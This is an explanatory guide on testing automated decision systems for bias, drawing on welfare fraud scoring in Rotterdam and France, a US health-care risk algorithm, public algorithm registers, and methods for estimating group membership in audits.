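# Checking automated decision systems for bias before and after launch

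## What these systems decide and how bias gets into them

Governments, employers, lenders and hospitals use software to help decide whom to investigate, hire, lend to or treat. A decision system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation decides, or strongly shapes, what happens to a person. Its operator, which laws often call the "deployer", is the organisation that uses it on people, and its vendor is the company that builds and supplies it. Bias is a systematic difference in how the system treats groups. The law mainly covers protected groups, which are people who share a trait, such as race, sex or disability, on which discrimination is illegal.

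The software can be very simple. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a spreadsheet and a script to score benefit claimants for fraud risk, as the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found in *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*. Other systems use machine learning, in which a program learns from past cases which characteristics tend to go with an outcome. New systems are still appearing, such as the algorithm that France Travail, the French employment agency, has tested on 7,000 files to choose which job seekers to check. It could eventually cover more than six million people, according to Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026).

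Some of the best-documented cases come from welfare agencies, because journalists and campaigners have used freedom-of-information laws to obtain the code. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code meant to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. CNAF, the French family benefits agency, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

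### One file, from record to consequence

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people and regularly checks that they are still entitled to it. Between 2017 and 2021 it used a machine-learning model, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, to choose some of the people to check. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code.

The model would represent a 28-year-old mother of two living on welfare in the city in 2020 as a row of 315 recorded features, including her age, sex, neighbourhood, marital status and language skills. Some features record caseworkers' opinions of her, including opinions about her appearance. The model consists of 500 decision trees, each of which applies up to nine tests to the features in sequence and produces a number. The software adds up these numbers and rescales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked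 everyone by score and referred people from the top tenth for investigation, on average about 1,000 a year. The threshold is the score at which the top tenth begins.

Rotterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, stresses that the model only helped decide whom to invite for an interview, and that an income consultant then judged whether the benefit was lawful. A 2023 letter from the city to its council, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers*, adds that a re-examination is a periodic conversation, not a fraud investigation, and runs the same way for people picked at random. Lighthouse Reports gives a harsher account, in which some referrals led only to a document check, but others led to home visits where investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and small errors cost people part or all of their benefit. On either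 account, the score mattered because it influenced who was re-examined.

The model learned to estimate risk from past investigations, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". A label is the recorded outcome that developers train a system to predict. Here, the "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud. The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is actually true. When Rotterdam investigated people at random, it found something unlawful in about 21 percent of cases, compared with around 50 percent in the training data. This difference is a first sign that the people in the training data did not resemble the city's claimants in general.

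Once a system has flagged some people and passed over others, there are four possible outcomes. Rotterdam's own evaluation put the model at 50 percent more accurate than selecting at random. If that means one and a half times as many hits per check, then 1,000 recipients, of whom the system flags 100, would divide roughly like this:

| | Something wrong with the benefit | Nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
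| Flagged | 32 true positives | 68 false positives |
| Not flagged | 178 false negatives | 722 true negatives |

The numbers are only an illustration, but they show roughly how a weak model performs. Two in three of the people it flags have done nothing wrong, and it misses most of the people it is meant to find. A welfare check harms the people it wrongly flags, while a system that hands out something people want, such as a job interview or extra medical care, harms those it wrongly passes over. Most bias tests compare these four counts between groups.

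### Where the bias comes from

The label is often a past human decision or depends on one. Rotterdam's training data included people investigated because of anonymous tips or in "theme" investigations of one kind of claimant, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports gives a hypothetical example in which tips uncover more fraud than theme investigations, and women mostly enter the data through tips. The model will then associate being a woman with fraud, even if women and men cheat equally often. If the city investigates more women as a result and trains next year's model on what it finds, the new data will reinforce the error. CNAF avoided this problem by training on a random sample of claimants' files, though its labels still depend on what an inspector notices and writes down.

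Some groups barely appear in the training data. People under 27 made up about 7 percent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have included about 880 of them, but the actual set included only 52. Age still had the most influence on the model's scores, and younger people received higher ones. A few unusual cases among those 52 could have affected the scores of every young claimant in the city.

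Bias also comes in through proxies, features that stand in for a protected trait. Around 20 of Rotterdam's variables concerned language, including whether a person had met the Dutch-language requirement that comes with welfare. The Netherlands' human rights institute has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin. Language matches origin only loosely, since some people born in the Netherlands read poorly and some well-off migrants speak no Dutch, but even a loose proxy can shift the results for a whole group.

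A system can also do harm when people use it for a purpose its makers did not plan for. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other federal agencies, lists this as a source of discrimination, along with skewed data and opaque models. The Dutch interior ministry had a map that rated how liveable streets were, partly from residents' migration backgrounds. Authorities used it to justify barring particular people from social housing in "problem areas", according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*. A system can also become outdated as policies change. According to CNAF's technical note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), its previous model was based on data from October 2015 to March 2017. The agency began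 using it in late 2019 and replaced it only in January 2026. In between, France reformed its in-work benefit and its housing aid, and began filling in claimants' income declarations for them. A model built before such a change can keep marking people as risky for mistakes they can no longer make on the new forms.

### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

Discrimination law separates two kinds of unequal treatment. Direct discrimination, called disparate treatment in US law, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. A likely example is a Dutch system for visa applications, also described by van Schie and colleagues, that counted nationality and gender as risk indicators. Disparate impact, which European law calls indirect discrimination, means that a practice is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Unequal results aren't automatically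 unlawful. French law, for example, allows a difference that serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means.

Deleting race or sex from the inputs removes the most direct route to disparate treatment but may do very little about disparate impact. Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness". Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that it fails because the remaining features still encode the trait.

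Rotterdam's treatment of parents shows how large that remainder can be. Lighthouse Reports first compared the scores of real parents and non-parents in the training data, and found parents over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. It then ran the model on two copies of the data, identical except that everyone in one copy had a child and nobody in the other did. In this test, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09. Most of the gap seems to have come from other traits common among parents, such as having been in a long relationship, so deleting the parenthood field would probably have left much of the gap in place.

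The city did try deleting fields. A 2021 letter from the responsible alderman, which van Schie and colleagues tabulate, lists the field for "woman" as removed, along with several fields on language and health. But the city kept "age at first childbirth", which is closely tied to sex because the city calculated it by subtracting the age of a mother's oldest child from her own. It also kept age, which ranked first by importance, although the city's later register entry lists age among the things the algorithm did not process.

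### What came out in Rotterdam

The code for Rotterdam's model contained a script that checked whether people of a given sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the riskiest tenth. The city's internal handbook did not mention it, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. When Lighthouse Reports ran tests of a similar kind, the gaps were plain to see:

- If everyone in the data struggled with Dutch, they were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as if everyone spoke it well.
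- Women were 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men.
- People in financial trouble were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people who were not.
- A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

These results are limited because the journalists had to work with the same unrepresentative data the city had used to train the model. Most results held in an artificial dataset they built as a cross-check, but the raw comparison between the sexes reversed, with men flagged slightly more often. The city also withheld the labels, so outsiders could not tell whether the high-scoring groups really had more irregularities, or whether innocent people in those groups were flagged more often than innocent people elsewhere. The tests do show that the model gave some groups much higher scores than others. That is difficult to defend on grounds of accuracy,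 because the model was so inaccurate that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing".

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own assessments had pointed the same way. The city said it had changed the selection of variables four times but could not remove the bias. Its audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* that using low literacy as a proxy could skew the results and that the city had too few safeguards against this. The city suspended the model in mid-2021, before the journalists published in 2023, and never used it again. By the time it was suspended, the model had been choosing people for about four years. The city also worked on a successor, but stopped because it could not rule out bias linked to origin.

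### France, and why complaints come too late

CNAF, which has scored claimants since 2010, runs a far larger system that now covers more than 13 million households, nearly half the French population. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, a joint project with the newspaper *Le Monde*, examined the version in use from 2014 to 2020. That version was much simpler than Rotterdam's system. Each of its 33 variables added a fixed amount to a total or subtracted one, and a formula turned the total into a score between 0 and 1. Most of the people it flagged scored 0.6 or more. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, while someone who worked and received disability benefit averaged 0.66. These averages are approximate because the journalists built the profiles without knowing how the variables are correlated in real households. However, an older analysis by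 CNAF also found a disparity between groups. In 2015, single-parent families faced more than twice as many investigations as their share of claimants would suggest.

Of the households the model flagged from 2019 on, 35 percent had to pay something back. In 17 percent of the investigations, CNAF turned out to owe the claimant money. The agency defended its variables as statistically sound and used "without discriminatory intent". That defense answers a charge of deliberate discrimination but not one of disparate impact, which does not depend on intent. Without an audit, the agency had no figures to answer a charge of disparate impact.

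Fifteen organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in late 2024, and ten more had joined them by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). That same month, CNAF introduced a new model that leaves out sex, nationality and address. The agency has published its source code for the first time. CNAF examined which populations were over-represented among the highest scores, concluded that the criteria it had kept were justified, and promised to track who actually gets checked. The claimants say the new variables still discriminate directly.

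All this came more than a decade after the scoring began, and the people affected had little chance of exposing the problem sooner. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* describes Juliette, a single mother whose family gave her money in 2022 to visit her critically ill father. A few months after his death, an investigator knocked on her door, and the investigation concluded that she owed thousands of euros. She did not know that an algorithm had flagged her. People could learn their scores only by filing a formal request under data protection law, so they first had to know that the scores existed. Rotterdam's audit office likewise found that claimants could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their being called in.

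Even a claimant who obtains her score, say 0.62, cannot tell whether it is fair without knowing how the same system scored thousands of other people. Someone has to pool the cases, and that tends to happen late. The Dutch student finance agency began using a fraud-risk algorithm in 2011. In 2023, according to van Schie and colleagues, a group of lawyers compared their files and reported that 97 percent of their 397 clients accused of fraud had a migration background. The lawyers' clients are not a random sample, but none of those students could have seen this pattern from their own letter.

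## Finding the systems in use and checking what each one predicts

The first step is an inventory, a list of the decision systems an organisation uses, because nobody can test a system they don't know exists. Governments that publish their inventories often call them registers. Whoever compiles an inventory has to decide what counts as a decision system, and a narrow definition can leave out harmful ones.

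New York City's agencies must report every tool that meets three criteria, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). The tool must use machine learning, predictive analytics or similar data analysis. It must make decisions or help staff make them. Those decisions must materially affect the public, for example their safety or access to services. A risk score that determines who gets a service counts if its inputs were chosen using machine learning. A model that predicts which city vehicles will break down doesn't count, because it has no material effect on the public. An online form that applies the eligibility rules in a state law doesn't count either, because the rules didn't come from data analysis.

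That last exclusion is the most doubtful, since rules that people write by hand can also disadvantage a group. The spreadsheet that Dutch municipalities used to score benefit claimants would count in New York only if someone had derived its scoring from data. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register is broader. It includes a decision tree, built on fixed business rules, that helps the health inspectorate prioritise new care providers, and classes it as "impactful". The broader definition is better for catching bias, because a disparity does the same harm whether a programmer or a learning algorithm wrote the rule. The length of a register is a poor guide to how much it covers, since New York's list also includes tools of little consequence, such as a program that captions the city comptroller's social media videos.

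### What a register entry should hold

A useful entry lets an outsider work out what a system predicts and how its predictions affect people. For example, New York's child welfare agency has an entry for a model that ranks open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child. The agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and a quality team uses the ranking to choose about 3,000 to review. The entry defines the label as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. A reader can see from this that the label depends on someone deciding that an allegation is substantiated, which is a possible problem.

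Agencies must fill in 18 items for each tool, including its purpose, its data, its vendor and how much it does without staff approval. The items don't include bias test results or how to appeal. Entries for bought products can contain even less information. For example, the captioning program's entry for training data is "Training data is proprietary to the vendor."

Dutch entries have fields for the goal, the reasons for using the system, the role of staff, the data and any impact assessments. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry covers Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam piloted in 2023 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to the entry, the city's analysis showed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". The entry gives no figures and does not name the exceptions. It also describes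 the pilot's evaluation as still to come, although the city last edited the entry two years after the model went out of use. Rotterdam's entry was wrong about whether its model used age. Someone other than the operator needs to check entries that operators write, and the entries would be more useful if they included the label, the date and results of the latest bias test, and a route for appeals.

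### How systems escape the list

By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined the Dutch register, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). It held 1,421 descriptions that April, up from 1,034 the previous July. Coverage is still incomplete: Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing, and called for registration to become mandatory for government bodies. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that 70 central government organisations reported 433 AI systems but only 5 percent of these were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Some of that gap is legitimate, because 167 of the systems were experimental and not every system had to be registered.

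New York City's list has grown from 31 tools in 2022 to 86 in 2025. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools at all, including the Department of Buildings and the Housing Authority. Some of those reports are probably right, but the city relies on what the agencies tell it. The New York State Comptroller criticised this in a follow-up audit in August 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory and that some of its risk assessments were voluntary. The city had only partly carried out all three recommendations from a 2023 audit, and there was still no consensus on what counts as AI, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city's technology office replied that its latest report listed a record number of tools. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a count of reported tools cannot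 show how many went unreported. A new city office, due by June 2026, will be responsible for analysing the tools and assessing their risks.

New York State's first inventory shows more exactly how systems slip through. Only 13 of about 100 agencies reported anything, and they listed 19 programs between them, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The reporters found several kinds of gap:

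- The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two tools but left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud.
- The State Police do not appear at all, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service that another agency did list.
- The children's services office is also missing, although it has publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers.
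- The criminal justice agency pays for police technology in the counties but does not track whether the recipients use AI.

Agencies can also ask the state to withhold an entry for privacy or safety reasons, and the state has not made clear how many it withheld. The state also left out "back-office" tools. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told New York Focus that agencies could reasonably disagree about routine internal uses, such as flagging cases for investigation (roughly what Rotterdam's model did).

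Some omissions may be deliberate. DutchNews.nl (2024) quotes a warning about "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because a lower classification lets an organisation avoid the stricter EU rules. California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way last year, despite public controversies over several programs. The New York reporters found missing systems by comparing the inventory with contracts and public announcements, and a government could do the same every year. It could also ask each department whether it uses any score or ranking to choose people, which is harder to misread than a question about AI.

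### When the label is the wrong target

Once a system is on the list, an overseer should ask what it predicts before testing how well it does so. The best-known example of why this matters comes from American health care, where some programmes give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so the hospitals and insurers that run these programmes use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

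In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital. They obtained risk scores and health records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They knew the label, the outcome the software was trained to predict, which outside researchers rarely do. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

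At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so the software was treating sicker Black patients as equal to healthier white ones. This happened because the label it was trained to predict was cost. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so software that predicted costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, such as transport, competing demands from work and childcare, and lower trust in the health system.

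An ordinary bias test could easily have missed this. A common one checks calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

E(Y | R, Black) = E(Y | R, white)

The test compares the average outcomes of Black and white patients with similar scores. If the outcome is cost, the software roughly passes. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. If the outcome is the number of chronic conditions, the software clearly fails. An auditor who had only the scores and the recorded costs would have run the first test and found almost nothing wrong.

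The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The second figure comes from a simulation. The researchers compared white patients above the threshold with Black patients below it, and whenever the white patient had fewer chronic conditions, they swapped the two. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally sick. So 46.5 percent is the Black share of the group after these swaps, and no actual model produced it. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present it as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When Obermeyer and colleagues really did train new models on different labels, the change was smaller, though still large:

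| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Part of the difference probably comes from the simulation's use of patients' actual health, which a model can only predict. In the table, the model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so the choice of label depends on what the programme is for.

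Doctors' judgement corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, while enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 percent. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It also worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, which removed 84 percent of the excess illness among Black patients at the same score.

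### An impact assessment, question by question

An impact assessment is a set of written questions about a system's purpose and likely harms, ideally answered before anyone builds or buys it. Some laws now require one. In *Algorithmic bias risk management*, Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed procedure for Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs. They recommend analysing the risks once a design or prototype exists but before development begins, while changes are still cheap. For a bought product, they recommend doing so after choosing candidates but before investing heavily. Ragnedda and Ruiu would add more pointed questions about proxies, alternatives and appeals.

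Another example from New York's register is a model that helps the child welfare agency decide which families to consider for housing vouchers. The agency has 100 vouchers for families who receive its prevention services. The model ranks families by how likely they are to apply and qualify for a homeless shelter within a year.

The Estonian procedure separates a system's direct goal, which is the task the software performs, from its indirect goal, which is the change the organisation wants. Here the direct goal is to rank families and the indirect goal is to prevent homelessness. Writing down both makes it easier to see when the software ranks families as intended but doesn't help prevent homelessness.

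The assessors list whom the system affects: the staff who use its output, the people the output concerns and any wider group. They also record whether staff just confirm the recommendation or reach their own judgement. In New York, a service provider meets the family and assesses its needs before offering a voucher. This helps prevent a voucher from going to the wrong family, but does less for a family ranked too low to get a meeting, unless the agency finds that family through one of its other methods.

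A model's label may not match its goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu want assessors to name every proxy and explain why it represents the underlying goal. A shelter application, for example, is a proxy for homelessness. A family that loses its home and moves in with relatives may never apply, so the records would count it as not needing help. If this is more common in some groups than in others, the model will rank those groups too low, and a test against recorded applications will not reveal the error. The register entry doesn't show whether this happens, but a caseworker could probably explain much of it in an afternoon.

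Assessors should record which alternatives the organisation considered and what would happen without the software. The agency could try a different label, rely on caseworkers' referrals, or hold a lottery among eligible families. With only 100 vouchers, a lottery is a serious option, and it also provides a baseline for judging the model.

To appeal, people need to see and correct their data, reach an official who can change the decision, and get an answer in time for it to help. Families can't do any of this if they don't know about the ranking, so the agency would have to tell them it exists.

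The Estonian team then turns the answers into 10 to 30 short scenarios, each linking an event to a specific harm. Working group members score each one's likelihood and impact, preferably in private first so that they don't influence each other. They score the serious ones again as if the planned fixes were in place. These scores are only informed opinions. A working group might suspect that cost understates illness among Black patients, but it would need data to find out by how much.

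At the end, someone with authority to accept risks for the organisation decides whether to use the system, change it or withdraw it, and signs the decision. Not building the system should be a real option throughout. Rotterdam chose that option when it dropped the successor to its fraud model. The choice is easier before an organisation has signed a contract and reorganised its staff around the software.

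### Whether an assessment can challenge the goal

Ragnedda and Ruiu object that most audits start too late. If an institution has already chosen its objective, an audit may certify an unequal policy. They call this risk "bias laundering": someone makes a political choice about what to predict, developers turn it into a technical target, and auditors check the system against that target. The choice then reaches the public with the authority of an audit. A system with perfectly balanced error rates can still serve a punitive welfare policy. They propose a "power test" to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can contest the result.

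Their remedy is also the best reply to the objection. They want to add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, without creating a new agency, and to give affected communities influence over the objective before launch. An assessment at that stage can still change the goal or stop the project.

Whether an assessment finds a problem with what a system predicts depends heavily on who carries it out. In the Estonian procedure, the system's owner is responsible for the assessment, and the official who accepts the remaining risks works for the same organisation. That arrangement could have caught the problem with health costs, because a hospital that wants to help its sickest patients has good reason to prefer a better label. A welfare agency assessing its own system is much less likely to conclude that it investigates poor people too much. Affected people are more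 likely to raise that concern, but the EU's AI Act only encourages operators to involve them "where appropriate".

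## Getting the data a bias test needs

A bias test compares how a system treats different groups, so the tester has to know which group each person belongs to. Many tests also need the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid or a claimant broke the rules. Operators often lack one or both. Privacy law discourages them from recording people's ethnicity, and they usually learn the outcome only for the people they chose to lend to or investigate.

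Which bias tests are possible depends on which data is missing. The simplest test compares selection rates, the share of each group that the system selects or flags. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this requires no data on outcomes. Comparing the system's mistakes across groups requires that data, so the journalists who tested Rotterdam's model without its labels couldn't compare how often it wrongly flagged each group.

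### Asking people

Organisations can ask people which group they belong to, but most people might not answer. Only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have given their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). The company decided that this sample was too small and too self-selected to use alone. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that US credit card and car loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race, but aren't allowed to ask applicants for their race, except through a voluntary question used only to check compliance.

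Missing answers can hide a large disparity. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 400 of them state their group, 200 in group A and 200 in group B. The software selects 100 of the 200 in A and 90 of the 200 in B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which here is 45 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.90. US agencies have a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of a problem, so this system seems fine. But the other 600 applicants might look like this:

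| | Selected in A | Selected in B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated their group | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |
| Did not | 165 of 300 | 105 of 300 | 0.64 |
| Everyone | 265 of 500 | 195 of 500 | 0.74 |

The tester sees only the first row, plus the fact that the software selected 270 of the 600 who didn't answer. An honest report would give bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data. Even if the tester knows that the 600 split evenly between the groups, the overall selection rates could be 74 percent for A and 18 percent for B, if all 270 were in A, or 20 percent for A and 72 percent for B, if all 270 were in B. The tester can't even establish which group has the lower selection rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that missing demographic data could be hiding breaches of the four-fifths rule in New York City's published hiring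 audits.

Recruiting more volunteers narrows the bounds slowly, because the new volunteers may be as unusual as the old ones. It probably helps more to pick a small random sample of the people who didn't answer and try hard to reach them.

People's willingness to share sensitive data also depends on who will keep it and whether they are paid. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing such data to check hiring software. Participants rated each arrangement from 0 to 100 (most acceptable). Keeping the data at a research centre scored 77, and keeping it at a specialised commercial company scored 57. Sharing data for free scored 40, while sharing it for a $5 gift card scored 80. When the scheme offered only basic privacy protection, non-white participants were more willing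 than white ones (80 against 74). This is encouraging because data on minorities is usually the scarcest. But the participants already take paid online surveys and were rating imaginary schemes, so real job applicants may be much less willing.

### Using records that someone else holds

A statistics office may already have the data that a system's operator lacks. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, used a fraud-risk algorithm to look for students wrongly claiming a grant for living away from home. The score depended only on the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. The agency had no data on students' origins, and early evidence of discrimination relied on surnames and people's impressions, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

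Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then supplied figures on country of birth and origin to Algorithm Audit, an organisation that tests algorithms for bias. For this kind of linkage, the office matches the operator's list of people to its own registers and releases only totals for each group. If the groups are large enough, nobody outside the office learns any one person's origin. The figures covered almost 300,000 students from 2014 and 2019, and they strengthened the case against the agency. Even among students with a low risk score, inspectors more often visited those of non-European descent, which suggests the score wasn't the only source of bias.

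Linkage is the best option when available, because it covers nearly everyone and doesn't depend on who volunteers. But a register contains only what the state records, which may not include disability or sexual orientation. Access is also limited. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that public bodies can occasionally get such figures on request, while private organisations can't request them.

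Holstege and colleagues also tried a method that needs no group data. Their software starts with all the students in one cluster and keeps splitting it to find clusters that the system flags unusually often. It then checks on separate data whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The most heavily flagged cluster contained more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and more people aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. Students in this cluster were also more likely to have a non-European migration background.

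This is weaker evidence for the method than it appears. DUO's rule gave higher scores to vocational students and to those living near their parents, so any competent search would have found a cluster of them. The important discovery, that these traits correlated with origin, came from the register. Without the register, an expert would have had to guess whom the cluster represented. The researchers present the tool only as a starting point for human experts.

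### Inferring group from surname and address

In the United States, testers often estimate race from a person's surname and address. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It takes two facts from census tables: how people with a given surname divide between racial groups, and what share of each group lives in a given area. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them. With only two groups, the formula is:

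P(Black | surname, area) = P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black) / [P(Black | surname) × P(area | Black) + P(white | surname) × P(area | white)]

Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 percent are white. The person lives in an area that is home to 0.02 percent of all Black people in the country and 0.005 percent of all white people. Then:

0.6 × 0.0002 / (0.6 × 0.0002 + 0.4 × 0.00005) = 0.00012 / 0.00014 ≈ 0.86

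Based on the surname alone, the odds that the person is Black rather than white are 6 to 4. A Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in this area, so the address raises the odds to 24 to 4, or an 86 percent chance. The real method uses six categories. For someone called Diaz in US postcode 90403, it gives an 81 percent chance of being Hispanic and a 13 percent chance of being white, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

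The formula assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails for broad categories. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that, within the census category "Asian", someone named Gupta is more likely than others in that category to live in the eastern United States. The tables also have errors. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names. Still, McCartan and colleagues find the probabilities generally accurate. A bigger problem arises when a tester uses them to measure a gap.

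### How wrong guesses shrink or inflate a gap

A tester can use the probabilities in two ways. Hard assignment puts each person in their most likely group, so the applicant in the example above counts as Black. Weighting splits each person between the groups, so the same applicant counts as 0.86 of a Black applicant and 0.14 of a white one.

Chen and colleagues show how hard assignment can overstate a gap, using an imaginary lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender therefore approves 70 percent of A and 30 percent of B, a gap of 40 points. A tester who guesses group from neighbourhood counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B, and so reports a gap of 100 points.

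A small change to the example makes the two methods err in opposite directions. Suppose the lender now also treats B worse within each neighbourhood:

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 56 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 77 of 100 |
| Poor neighbourhood | 9 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 23 of 100 |
| Both | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 | |

The true gap is 30 points. Hard assignment compares the two neighbourhoods' approval rates, 77 and 23 percent, and gives a gap of 54 points. Weighting estimates A's approval rate as 0.7 × 77 + 0.3 × 23 = 60.8 percent and B's as 0.3 × 77 + 0.7 × 23 = 39.2 percent, a gap of 21.6 points. Weighting understates the gap here because it gives neighbours the same group probabilities, so it misses any difference in how the lender treats neighbours from different groups. If the lender favoured B within each neighbourhood, weighting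 would overstate the gap.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications in which people had stated their race. When the researchers guessed race from the area alone, hard assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Classifying only people with a probability above 90 percent of belonging to one group excluded 63 percent of the sample and overstated the gaps even more. These errors have legal consequences. A US regulator relied on the surname-and-address method in a case that led to a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics argued that the method exaggerated the disparity.

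Weighting can miss more than half of a gap. McCartan and colleagues tested it on North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The true difference between Black and white voters in the share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighting estimate was only 24.1. Their corrected method gave an estimate of 48.5. It assumes that surname has no connection with the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, so that differences in outcome between surnames within an area reflect race alone. This is reasonable for party registration, but it fails if someone discriminates by name, as a recruiter reading CVs might, and a bias test may be meant to detect that kind of discrimination.

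A tester who has to rely on guesses should at least report which method produced the figure and whether it is probably too high or too low. If there's reason to think the disadvantaged group also does worse than its neighbours, a weighted estimate that already shows a large gap is fairly strong evidence of a real one, but finding no gap is much weaker evidence that none exists.

### Testing on data that nobody can read

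Whether people report their ethnicity or someone estimates it, somebody normally has to hold a list of names and ethnicities. Encrypted joint computation avoids the need for such a list. Two organisations each hold part of the data, and software calculates the result without showing either one the other's part.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a version designed for hiring. An employer in the EU generally can't rely on candidates' consent to use sensitive data, because candidates may worry that they won't get the job if they refuse. So an independent third party asks them for the data, and only after they know whether they got the job. Suppose a candidate's answer has the code 3. The third party picks a random number, say 58, sends the employer 61, and keeps −58. It then deletes the original answer. Neither number reveals anything by itself, but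 the two add up to 3, and the software can add them inside an encrypted calculation that outputs only group totals. Candidates who decline get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who took part.

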